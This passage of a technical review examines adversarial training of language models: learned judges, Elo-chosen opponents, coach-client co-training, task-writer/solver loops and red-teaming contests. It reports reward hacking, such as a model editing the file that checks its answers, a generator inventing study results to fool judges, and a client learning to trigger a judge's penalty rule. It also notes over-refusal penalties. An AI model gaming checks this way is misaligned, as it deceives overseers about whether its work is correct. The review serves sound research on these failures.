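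Diversity clearly collapsed under the frozen judge, Haiku, but this doesn't show that freezing the judge caused the collapse. The trained judge was trained on thousands of reference abstracts, while Haiku was given only one at a time. A fairer comparison would have used a judge trained on the references and then frozen.

In the last experiment, the generator wrote abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. People who had or were studying for biomedical PhDs tried to pick the generated abstract from a pair. They were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the generator was trained and 21% to 37% for abstracts written by three leading commercial models. Five language models acting as judges were wrong about 35% of the time, compared with at most 4% before the generator was trained.

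This measures how closely an abstract resembles real ones, not whether it is true. The generator was given only the title of each application, so it had no results to report. But one of its abstracts cites preliminary studies in which a new kidney treatment worked better in mice than the leading drug candidate. All five models and most of the experts mistook that abstract for a real one. If real abstracts describe promising findings, the generator is rewarded for inventing some.

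### Adding a check for correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a judge with a checker. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), multiplies two rewards:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times D(x, y)$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. The second is the judge's probability that the answer comes from a set of demonstrations, usually written by people. VARL therefore has two outside signals, the checker and the demonstrations.

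Using the probability itself matters because a reward based on its log-odds could give the generator more for a wrong answer than for a correct one. For example, a correct answer to which the judge gave a 1% probability would earn about −4.6, while a wrong answer would earn 0.

In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the checker alone also raised accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. For stories, another language model's preference replaced the checker. When the model was trained on that preference alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones and won almost as many comparisons.

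The most relevant test for feedback loops used a flawed checker. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that tested its solution. When trained on the checker alone, it learned to edit the file, and its cheating rate stayed above 96% even with a KL penalty. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the judge could recognise it as typical of the model. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, so the judge did not need perfect examples, only ones in which cheating was rare.

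Without the checker, the judge's reward barely improved accuracy in bug fixing or the puzzles. This seems to conflict with the results for RAL, but the training setups differed greatly. Damani and colleagues made one pass through the puzzle data, about 120 steps, with a judge the same size as the generator. Bou and colleagues' best puzzle run used a judge almost 20 times larger than the generator and took about 4,000 steps to overtake training with the checker.

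Judges can also learn the wrong differences. When Damani and colleagues showed the judge complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when the judge saw only another model's summaries of plot, style and tone.

### Keeping the judge useful

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* retrains the judge from its starting point each round to limit the build-up of errors, as do Shi and colleagues. RAL and VARL update the judge continuously, so they need other ways to stabilise training.

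An untrained judge gives more or less arbitrary scores, and a generator that trains on them learns nothing useful. Damani and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which they train the judge alone for 20 steps before updating the generator. Bou and colleagues instead use "warm-up" to mean an initial period in which the judge never skips an update.

A judge can also become so good that it recognises every generated answer and scores them all close to zero. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003. VARL compares each score with the group's average, so these small differences barely affect the generator. RAL also divides by the spread of the scores, which magnifies the differences even if they are only noise. To keep the judge from becoming too good, Damani and colleagues update it only when its accuracy on the latest answers is below 80%. Bou and colleagues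 set the limit at 75% for most tasks and 90% for multiplication. They also cap the number of consecutive skipped updates, usually at 50, so that the judge does not fall too far behind.

**Replay.** A judge that trains only on the latest answers may no longer detect tricks the generator used earlier. The generator can then return to one of them, and the two models repeat the same cycle, much like the players in the Sunday example. Damani and colleagues take half of the judge's generated examples from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. In the grant experiment, old answers and their matching references made up a third of each batch. The judge's accuracy on current answers repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high.

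**A slower copy of the judge.** In the same experiment, one copy of the judge was trained while a second copy set the generator's rewards. After each update, the second copy moved 0.5% of the way towards the first. At that rate, halving a gap between them takes about 138 updates, so a sudden change in the trained copy affects the generator's rewards only gradually.

Neither study isolates the effect of each stabiliser, so it is unclear which ones matter most. Even with the stabilisers, the grant generator's success at fooling the judges rose and fell repeatedly, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the instability without eliminating it.

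## Experiments with two competing generators

A second generator can supply a competing answer, but the label for which answer is better must come from another source. Recent experiments have used a frozen judge, a rule based on how each answer was made, or human annotators, and this choice often matters as much as the competition does.

### Opponents chosen by rating

Elo-Evolve is the simplest case because only one model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against three frozen opponents: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and the newer Qwen3-8B. A fifth model, Qwen3-14B, judged the contests. The method picks opponents by Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. If the learner has rating $R_\pi$ and opponent $M$ has rating $R_M$, the learner's expected win rate and its rating update after a batch of contests are

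$$E_M = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_M - R_\pi)/400}}, \qquad R_\pi \leftarrow R_\pi + \sum_i 32\,(S_i - E_{M_i})$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the Bradley-Terry rule on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The learner starts at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000, figures that the researchers set from each model's size and estimated ability. At the start the learner should beat the 14B model 43% of the time, so a win adds about 18 points and a loss costs about 14.

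For each prompt, the method draws an opponent with probability

$$p(M) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|R_\pi - R_M|}{T}\right)$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours opponents with similar ratings. With $T = 200$, the first draws pick the 14B model 79% of the time, the 32B model 18% and Qwen3-8B 4%. With $T = 20$ they practically always pick the 14B model, and with $T = 2000$ each opponent gets between 28% and 38%. As the learner's rating climbs, the likeliest opponent changes from the 14B model to the 32B model and then to Qwen3-8B.

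The argument for evenly matched opponents is based on how the reward works. The learner writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer earns 1 if it beats the opponent's and 0 otherwise, and training compares each reward with the average for that prompt. If every answer wins or every answer loses, all the rewards equal the average and the prompt provides no training signal. With eight answers per prompt, this would happen on about 66% of prompts if the learner won 5% of its contests, but on fewer than 1% if it won half.

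The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results after 500 training steps and MT-Bench results after 300 and 500 steps. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10. The starting model had a win rate of 33.4% on AlpacaEval 2 (33.6% adjusted for length) and an MT-Bench score of 7.84.

| Opponent | Win rate | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench, step 300 | MT-Bench, step 500 |
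|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a reward model's scores) | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.91 | 7.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.6% | 35.7% | 8.13 | 7.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.96 | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 8.15 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 31.9% | 8.02 | 7.90 |
| Chosen by rating | 51.2% | 38.0% | 8.04 | 7.82 |

Elo-Evolve, which chooses opponents by rating, had the best adjusted win rate, but it led score-based training, which uses no opponent, by 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues rank Elo-Evolve first, fixed opponents second and score-based training last, but score-based training had a higher adjusted win rate than training against any fixed opponent in the table.

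Most of the raw gain seems to come from longer answers. Elo-Evolve raised the raw win rate by 17.8 points but the length-adjusted win rate by only 4.4. The researchers had tried to prevent this by giving no reward to answers more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, but that limit evidently still left a lot of room for longer answers. In the run against Llama-3.1-70B, the raw win rate rose 14 points, while the adjusted rate ended below the starting model's.

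### The opponent that could not have weakened

Elo-Evolve's MT-Bench score fell from 8.04 to 7.82 between steps 300 and 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the learner adapting to a weaker opponent. By step 500 the learner was mostly facing Qwen3-8B, whose own score they say had fallen from 8.15 to 7.86.

This can't be right, because Qwen3-8B was frozen and the researchers had generated and stored all the opponents' answers before training began. The figures 8.15 and 7.86 are in their results, but they are the scores of the seven-billion-parameter learner in the separate run where Qwen3-8B was its only opponent.

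A simpler explanation is that training went on too long. Scores fell between the two steps in six of the seven runs in the table, including the one with no opponent, and fell most in the run against the 1.5B model. Some of the drop may also be noise, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

A longer run with $T = 20$ suggests the same thing. It reached the highest final Elo rating of the three temperatures, 2400, which implies beating Qwen3-8B 91% of the time. Yet at step 900 its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 50.8% to 43.6%. The paper's explanation is again that Qwen3-8B deteriorated. But if the learner had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, one would expect its rating inside the loop to rise while its results on an outside test got worse.

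The judge, Qwen3-14B, made many mistakes when the researchers tested it on pairs of creative-writing answers that experts had graded from 1 to 5. It picked the better answer 55% of the time for pairs one grade apart, 56% for pairs four grades apart, and about 64% at best for pairs between those extremes. The researchers present this as evidence for using comparisons instead of scores, because the same model's scores had almost no correlation with the experts' grades. That is a fair argument against the scores, but it doesn't show that the comparisons are reliable.

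### How strong should an opponent be?

The learner that trained against the weakest opponent, the 1.5B model, did surprisingly well. At steps 100 and 300, it had the highest length-adjusted win rate of any run (37.2% and 37.5%), and its MT-Bench score of 8.13 at step 300 was almost the best. The argument about wasted prompts implies the opposite, because a 7B model should beat a 1.5B model on most prompts.

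There are at least two possible explanations. If the small model writes short answers, the 300-word cap restricts its rival more. Or the waste itself may have helped, because with fewer informative prompts the learner changes less and has less chance to exploit the judge. The raw win rate in that run rose by only about 4 points, which is consistent with both explanations.

Evidence from evaluation favours opponents of medium strength. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the common opponent when a judge ranked the others. They compared each ranking with one based on comparisons between every pair of models. The correlation was 0.96 when the opponent was a mid-ranked model, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 when it was the strongest, OpenAI's o3. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other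 model, so the results on those prompts can't be used to tell which model is second best.

The same logic applies to Elo-Evolve's training, where a prompt is useful only if the learner's own answers get different verdicts against the same opponent. But more signal isn't necessarily better in training, because the learner is optimising against the judge, which nobody does in evaluation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also indicate how many prompts such tests need to detect a small difference. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts where two models' verdicts differ (a gap of around 5 points in win rate), confirming the difference takes about 1,100 prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so Elo-Evolve's 0.6-point lead is far too small to rely on.

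*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) runs the strength schedule in the opposite direction. It builds on SPARTA ALIGNMENT, the method in which a pool of models duel and judge one another. The schedule aims to pair models with the widest gaps in reputation at first and near-equals by the end, on the theory that lopsided duels give clear preference pairs early and close ones give finer distinctions later. But all the models start with the same reputation, so the earliest pairings reflect little real difference in strength.

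The method also learns which prompts to use, raising or lowering a prompt's chance of being drawn again after each duel. Thirty percent of the prompt's reward is for difficulty, provided the answers are not hopeless. The other 70% is for a score gap close to a target, which shrinks from 60% of the judges' scale to 15% over the run. On mathematics problems, the choice of prompts stayed nearly uniform for the first five of eight rounds. By the last round, the five most favoured prompts were about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as the average prompt.

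Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the method beat SPARTA ALIGNMENT by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2% in three pools of models. That version of the method used reinforcement learning, whereas SPARTA ALIGNMENT uses DPO. When both used DPO, the method averaged 0.548 against SPARTA ALIGNMENT's 0.524 in the first pool, 0.540 against 0.533 in the second and 0.576 against 0.579 in the third. Reinforcement learning may therefore account for much of the improvement that Hahn and colleagues attribute to choosing prompts.

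None of these studies establishes which opponent is best, but they support using varied opponents somewhat more than any particular rule for matching opponents by strength. Elo-Evolve did best at a temperature that mixed all three opponents, and SPARTA ALIGNMENT also depended more on varied opponents than on matched ones.

### A coach and a client trained on the same conversations

In Elo-Evolve the opponents never change, so the learner can eventually surpass them. DACT, a system by Long and colleagues, trains both sides. One plays a health coach and the other a simulated client in motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the coach draws out the client's own reasons for changing. The two are separate sets of added weights on one frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both start by imitating conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini.

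The preference pairs come from a tree. A conversation runs normally up to some turn and then branches: the coach writes three alternative replies, the client writes three responses to each, and both do so once more. That makes 81 endings, and each round uses three such trees. A frozen judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores every coach reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities, namely encouraging talk of change, responding well to arguments against change, and empathy. The value of turn $n$ on quality $d$ is then

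$$Q_d(n) = r_d(n) + \gamma \, \frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n' \in C(n)} Q_d(n')$$

where $r_d(n)$ is the judge's score, $C(n)$ is the set of replies to that turn, and $\gamma$ discounts what happens later. At the end of a branch only the score remains. Client turns get a score of zero, so their value depends entirely on how well the coach does afterwards.

One coach reply is chosen over another if its values are at least as high on all three qualities and higher on at least one. If each reply is better on some quality, the pair is dropped, which avoids having to weigh qualities such as empathy and change talk against each other. For the client, the rule is reversed. If one client remark leads to coach values of 4, 4 and 4, and another leads to 2, 3 and 4, the second is chosen because it made the coach do worse on two qualities and no better on the third.

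Each model then trains with DPO. The coach's reference model is its own previous version, but the client's reference model is always the starting client, which limits how far the client can drift.

To find out whether training the client helps, Long and colleagues repeated the run with the client frozen. They tested the coaches from both runs against the trained client from round 8:

| Coach after round | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
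|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides trained | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| Client frozen | 2.80 | 2.94 | 3.10 | 3.11 | 3.10 |

The reported explanation for the plateau is that the frozen client runs out of difficult things to say. Once the coach can handle all of them, its three candidate replies score about the same, so they provide no useful preference pairs.

That is plausible, and the difference is large. But the test favours the co-trained coach, which was trained against this client and close variants of it, while the other coach was never trained against anything similar. The main comparison includes three outside clients, played by GPT-5.4-mini, but it omits the frozen-client coach. It instead compares DACT with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model whose prompt included the judge's scoring rules. DACT led by 0.92 points against the round-8 client, but the two were practically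 level against the three outside clients, averaging about 4.24 and 4.21. Matching GPT-5.5 with a 32B model is still a good result, even though the judge used to train DACT also scored the test.

### What the human check found

Long and colleagues asked a trained practitioner to rank 80 of the coach's preference pairs without seeing the judge's scores. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of them, or 77.5%. There were 20 pairs from each of four rounds:

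| Round | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 80% | 65% | 75% |

The researchers suggest that agreement fell because the coach improved. Early on, one of the two replies often contains an obvious error, such as unrequested advice. Later, both replies are competent and the judge has to rely on subtler differences. If so, labels become less reliable just as further improvement gets harder. With only 20 pairs per round, though, the drop from 18 agreements to 13 could be due to chance.

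The overall figure is probably too favorable, because the researchers picked the pairs with the largest gaps in value, while training also used pairs with smaller gaps. Only one person ranked the selected pairs, and nobody checked the client's pairs.

The loop had its strangest effect on the client. To see what the client had learned, the researchers ran each round's client against the same untrained coach. From the start of training to round 8, the share of the client's turns that were mainly emotional rose from 13.5% to 82.5%, while the share that were ambivalent about change fell from 80% to 14%. The client had learned to trigger the judge's rule that lowered the coach's score most, under which a coach who tries to draw out talk of change from an upset client can score at most 2 for it.

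Real clients may not behave like this. The reward depended on how difficult the client was, not how realistic, and the anchor to the starting client did not prevent the shift. By round 13 the share of emotional turns had fallen back to about half, perhaps because the coach had learned to deal with them. The untrained coach scored 2.99 against the starting client, 2.50 against the round-4 client and 2.82 against the round-13 client, so the client did not get steadily harder during training.

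### Labels that do not depend on the judge's scores

A frozen judge limits what either generator can learn from it. J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, trains the judge along with a task writer and a solver that start from the same base model. The method labels pairs of answers by how they were made, so that the judge does not train on its own verdicts.

There are two kinds of pair. In a role pair, the solver's answer is preferred to the task writer's attempt at the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In a decomposition pair, the task writer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the task writer combines the results. This combined answer is preferred to the solver's answer to the whole task without splitting it. Role pairs show the judge answers below the solver's current level, while decomposition pairs are meant to show it answers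 above that level.

In each round, the task writer first trains for 5 steps to write tasks that the solver scores badly on, with a penalty for repeating itself. The solver then trains for 15 steps on a filtered selection of those tasks. Finally, the judge trains for 8 steps on equal numbers of the two kinds of pair.

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with two earlier methods that also generate their own tasks: G-Zero, which compares answers written with and without a hint, and R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct. On average across Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, J-Zero beat R-Zero, the better of the earlier methods, by 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on three open-ended ones. The earlier methods peaked after two rounds, while the four-billion-parameter J-Zero model was still improving when its run ended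 after ten.

Other language models judged the open-ended tests, which is better than using the training judge. But the stopping rule used outside information. For every method, the researchers stopped training when the average score on either group of benchmarks began to fall, and kept the version from before the fall. A developer without benchmarks would not have known when to stop.

### Do the assumed orderings hold?

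The labels are reliable only to the extent that the solver outperforms the task writer and a combined answer is better than a direct one. Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by showing Claude Opus 4.8 the pairs from each round in both orders.

The role pairs remained fairly reliable. The solver's answer won 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. The researchers attribute the decline to harder tasks, on which both models struggle.

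In the first round, the supposedly better answer in the decomposition pairs won only 21.1% of the time, so nearly four in five labels were wrong. Its win rate stayed below 50% through the third round, passed 50% in the fourth and later reached 70% to 80%. The proposed explanation is that splitting a task helps only once the solver can handle the parts.

Chu and colleagues point out that the role pairs are reliable early and the decomposition pairs later, so the judge always has a usable signal. But the judge trains on both kinds together, with no way to identify which kind is reliable at the time. With equal numbers of each, only about 54% of the first round's labels agreed with Claude's verdicts, and nothing inside the loop would have revealed the disagreement.

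Even so, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test for reward models, rose steadily over the ten rounds from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain was on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. The bad labels may have done so little harm partly because there were so few of them. Each round had eight steps of 64 pairs, which makes 512 pairs per round and about 5,000 in the whole run.

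### What the judge already knew

J-Zero's title describes self-evolution "from zero data". This is true of the tasks and answers inside the loop, but the judge starts as an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model already trained on 26 million preference pairs.

Those pairs come from more than 40 public collections and were selected partly through human judgment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how annotators first checked a smaller set by hand. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs over eight rounds, with pairs chosen in each round for their resemblance to the reward model's mistakes. The resulting reward models sorted the remaining tens of millions without further human help. The roughly 5,000 pairs from J-Zero's own loop are a very small addition to the 26 million.

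An experiment with the four-billion-parameter model shows how much the judge's head start matters:

| Method | Checkable benchmarks | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, judge frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, decomposition pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The frozen Skywork judge alone accounts for about two thirds of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero on the checkable benchmarks and a little under half on the open-ended ones. R-Zero and G-Zero had no such judge, so the headline gains of 4.2 and 8.0 points are partly due to the Skywork data.

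The remaining gain, 1.7 points on the checkable benchmarks and 4.4 on the open-ended ones, comes from training the judge and is the better evidence for the method. The frozen-judge run improved about as fast as the trained-judge run for three rounds and then levelled off, as Chu and colleagues predicted. Training a smaller judge of three billion parameters added only 0.6 and 2.8 points, respectively.

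The gains also depended on the choice of generator. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, J-Zero gained 1.9 points over the starting model on the checkable benchmarks and 0.4 on the open-ended ones, compared with 9.5 and 11.2 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from a base model learning to behave like an assistant, which training with a good judge can achieve fairly quickly.

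### Opponents that look for unsafe answers

This kind of contest suits safety training because one model can search for requests that the other handles badly. Zheng and colleagues' 2024 two-player game is an early example. A fixed classifier scores the safety of the solver's answers, and the task writer's reward for variety depends on how much a request differs from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The table shows how often the solver gave unsafe answers on three collections of harmful requests.

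| Solver's training | Anthropic's red-teaming data | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the game | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Game without the variety reward | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
| Game with the variety reward | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Competition alone improved little on ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the variety reward cut the remaining failures by at least a third, and sometimes by half or more. Zheng and colleagues found that without this reward, the task writer kept producing harmful requests that followed a single pattern, and the solver learned to handle that pattern. A moderate weight on variety worked better than a strong one.

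A solver can also do well on such tests by refusing too much. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon competition that penalized this. Five university teams built systems that tried to get insecure code or help with cyberattacks from a coding assistant, and five teams built assistants that tried to stay safe. A defending team's score was its success rate multiplied by the fourth power of its assistant's usefulness relative to the original model. An assistant that kept 90% of its usefulness therefore lost about a third of its score.

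In each of four tournaments, every attacking system held 200 conversations with every defending one, producing 19,683 usable conversations in total. The labels came from outside both systems. A program first checked the code for known weaknesses. If it found none, three annotators with security experience decided by majority whether the assistant had helped with something malicious. All three agreed on about 73% of conversations, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

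Goyal and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, an older open model, on conversations in which the defender had behaved safely. Its rate of secure code rose from 72.6% to 86.0%, and its refusals of malicious requests rose from 57.1% to 73.9%. The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 18.47% and 29.42%, which correspond to 13.4 and 16.8 percentage points. The experiment shows that the data are useful, but it did not compare them with an equally large dataset made without competition, so it does not show that competition made them useful.

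Having several teams added some variety. The average difference in meaning between conversations was 0.290 for those from the same attacking team and 0.321 for those from different teams. Teams also rewrote their systems between tournaments, and attackers who did well in one tournament often did worse in the next, after the defenders had seen their methods.

Attackers were scored for variety, but in the later tournaments most teams concentrated on insecure code, which was easier to obtain than help with attacks. The simulated client had settled on emotional turns in much the same way. The variety score measured differences in wording and could not prevent this. Goyal and colleagues propose combining the success rates for the different kinds of failure with a harmonic mean, which is low when any one rate is low. A team that succeeds 50% of the time on one kind and 2% on the other would score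 26% on an ordinary average but under 4% on a harmonic one.

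## Experiments with a task writer and a solver, with and without a filter

Two competing generators still need prompts. If one model also writes the prompts, and gets a higher reward when the other model, the solver, does badly on them, the supply of prompts has no obvious limit and the tasks can get harder as the solver improves. *Absolute Zero* (2025) used this loop for code, with a single model that wrote small programming tasks and then solved them. Running the code showed whether its answers were right.

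Most subjects have no such check. A newly invented maths problem, for example, comes without a solution, and the model that wrote it may not be able to solve it. Researchers therefore often have the solver answer many times and treat the most common answer as correct. They assume that mistakes will be spread over many different answers, so that no wrong answer is as common as the correct one. If a solver is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over a dozen wrong answers, the correct answer will almost always be the most common among 16 attempts.

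Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues did this with a seven-billion-parameter maths model, and on two of three problem sets it matched a model trained on true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the model ended up giving nearly the same final answer to every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and it earned the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

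### Sixteen answers to one task

Some systems reward each answer by the share of attempts in its group that give the same answer. If $k$ of 16 attempts give an answer, it earns $k/16$. Suppose the task is to predict what a program prints, the correct output is 12, and the solver sometimes predicts 13.

| Attempts saying 12 | Attempts saying 13 | Reward for 12 | Reward for 13 | Average reward | Share correct |
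|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.53 | 62.5% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.53 | 37.5% |
| 0 | 16 | – | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The first two groups earn the same average reward, although most answers are right in one and wrong in the other. The third group earns the maximum reward with no correct answers. This state is also hard for the model to leave, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward provides no training signal.

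He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, for a fixed set of problems, a majority-vote reward drives the model towards its initial majority answer to each one, assuming the majority never changes. In practice, they could delay the collapse but not prevent it, and even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

Wrong votes can still be fairly harmless for a while. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a model learns from many problems at once, so errors that push it in unrelated directions largely cancel. When they reversed 20% of the true labels at random, the expected update still pointed the same way as with correct labels, and majority-vote errors behaved like these random errors. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length, the expected update's similarity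 to the correct-label update fell from about 1 to 0.29.

Those experiments used human-written problems and short training runs. Even so, after 20 steps, training on votes had raised majority accuracy on a maths benchmark from 74.7% to only 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on true answers. A task writer adds a risk because it chooses the problems. If it is rewarded more for tasks that the solver gets wrong, it may keep writing tasks on which the solver's errors are alike.

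### The same rewards with and without a filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether it helps to control which tasks enter training. They used one four-billion-parameter Qwen model with two prompts, one for each role. The task writer produces a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The experiments varied three things:

- The solver earns its reward either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts.
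- The task writer earns more when the solver fails, measured either against the true output or against the output that the task writer itself claims.
- The filter, when it is on, admits a task only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response in a readable format gets in.

A second version replaced Python with a made-up language of 15 operators that was not in the model's pretraining data. Every valid program in this language returns a single whole number, so its output cannot be ambiguous. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

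| Task writer's standard | Solver's reward | Filter | Python (start: 0.14) | Made-up language (start: 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
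| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every Python run learned when the filter was on, and rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correctness. Without the filter, every Python run ended below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. Solvers that earned rewards for agreement converged on the same wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, their average reward was close to 1 while their accuracy was close to 0, as in the third row of the 16-answer example. When solvers instead earned rewards for true outputs, the task writer drifted towards programs whose output can change from one run to the next, for example because it depends on the order in which Python stores a set. Such a task has no single true answer, so even a reward based on running the code became uninformative.

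Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tried prevents collapse without it. Results on the second task narrow that claim. Unfiltered solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting level there, while those trained on agreement fell well below it. The researchers attribute this to the task's language, which gives every task a definite answer and so excludes the ambiguous ones a filter would remove. That seems right, but it means that the Python result is largely about ambiguous tasks, and that a reliable reward can be enough to prevent collapse when tasks are unambiguous.

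Using true outputs without a filter was not clearly enough for learning. In the made-up language, the filtered runs scored 0.60 to 0.63, and the unfiltered runs with true outputs scored 0.50 and 0.58. But with 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.60 means very little.

The filter is also an outside signal, because it uses a Python interpreter to establish that a problem has a right answer, though it doesn't reveal that answer to the solver. In the runs that rewarded only agreement, the training signal therefore didn't come from the model's own outputs alone.

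### Why true answers sped up the collapse

In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, a task writer with access to true outputs made the solver collapse faster, although one would expect it to make training safer. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. "Proposer" is their term for the task writer, and "grounded" means that its reward depends on true outputs.

Their explanation is that such a task writer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs. The solver's 16 attempts agree most easily on these tasks, so it reaches a consensus sooner, but its reward does not depend on whether the consensus is correct.

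This can't be the whole explanation. With the filter on, every task is a program that runs and gives a stable output, yet the same combination of rewards reached 0.67. Clean tasks must therefore cause harm only when mixed with bad ones. The task writer's incentives may also contribute. A task writer that supplies its own reference output can earn a high reward by claiming a wrong one, whatever the solver does. If its reward depends on the true output, it has to find tasks that the solver gets wrong, and an agreement reward then reinforces those wrong answers.

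The paradox is about speed, since both Python runs ended near zero. In the made-up language, the run with true outputs finished higher, at 0.38 versus 0.18, so the effect may be specific to the Python setting.

### Loosening the filter by degrees

Filters are rarely perfect, so it matters how many bad tasks a system can tolerate. Pu and colleagues also trained on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs that failed the check, using the agreement reward and the task writer's claimed outputs.

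At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate validation tasks of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Validation accuracy was still 0.651 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but dropped to 0.004 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. A developer who watched only a broader validation score, which mixed in other kinds of task, would have missed this collapse, because that score was still slightly above its starting level at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and fell below it only at $\varepsilon = 0.7$.

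The share of bad data at each threshold depends on how often the task writer's programs fail. If half of them fail, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ makes about 5% of the admitted tasks bad. If 90% fail, the share is 31%. A task writer that gets worse can therefore contaminate its own training data faster even if the filter stays the same.

The researchers also tried a strict filter for 150 steps, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$. This run kept up with the fully strict run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, against 0.686 for the strict run. Yet a run with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ from the beginning had lost almost no accuracy. Loosening the filter later should not be so much worse than starting with it loose, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs and that the exact thresholds are uncertain.

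A strict filter can also leave few new tasks to train on. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the task writer's outputs entered the pool. Learning slowed after about step 160, when most of the remaining gains came from reusing old tasks, and stopped at around step 440. Loosening the filter did not help, mainly because there were too few new tasks of suitable difficulty.

### R-Zero's declining labels

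When no checker is available for math problems, the filter has to rely on agreement among the solver's answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate copies of a base model. In each round, the task writer proposes 8,000 problems and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and a problem stays in the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match it. The task writer's reward is highest when half of the answers match the label.

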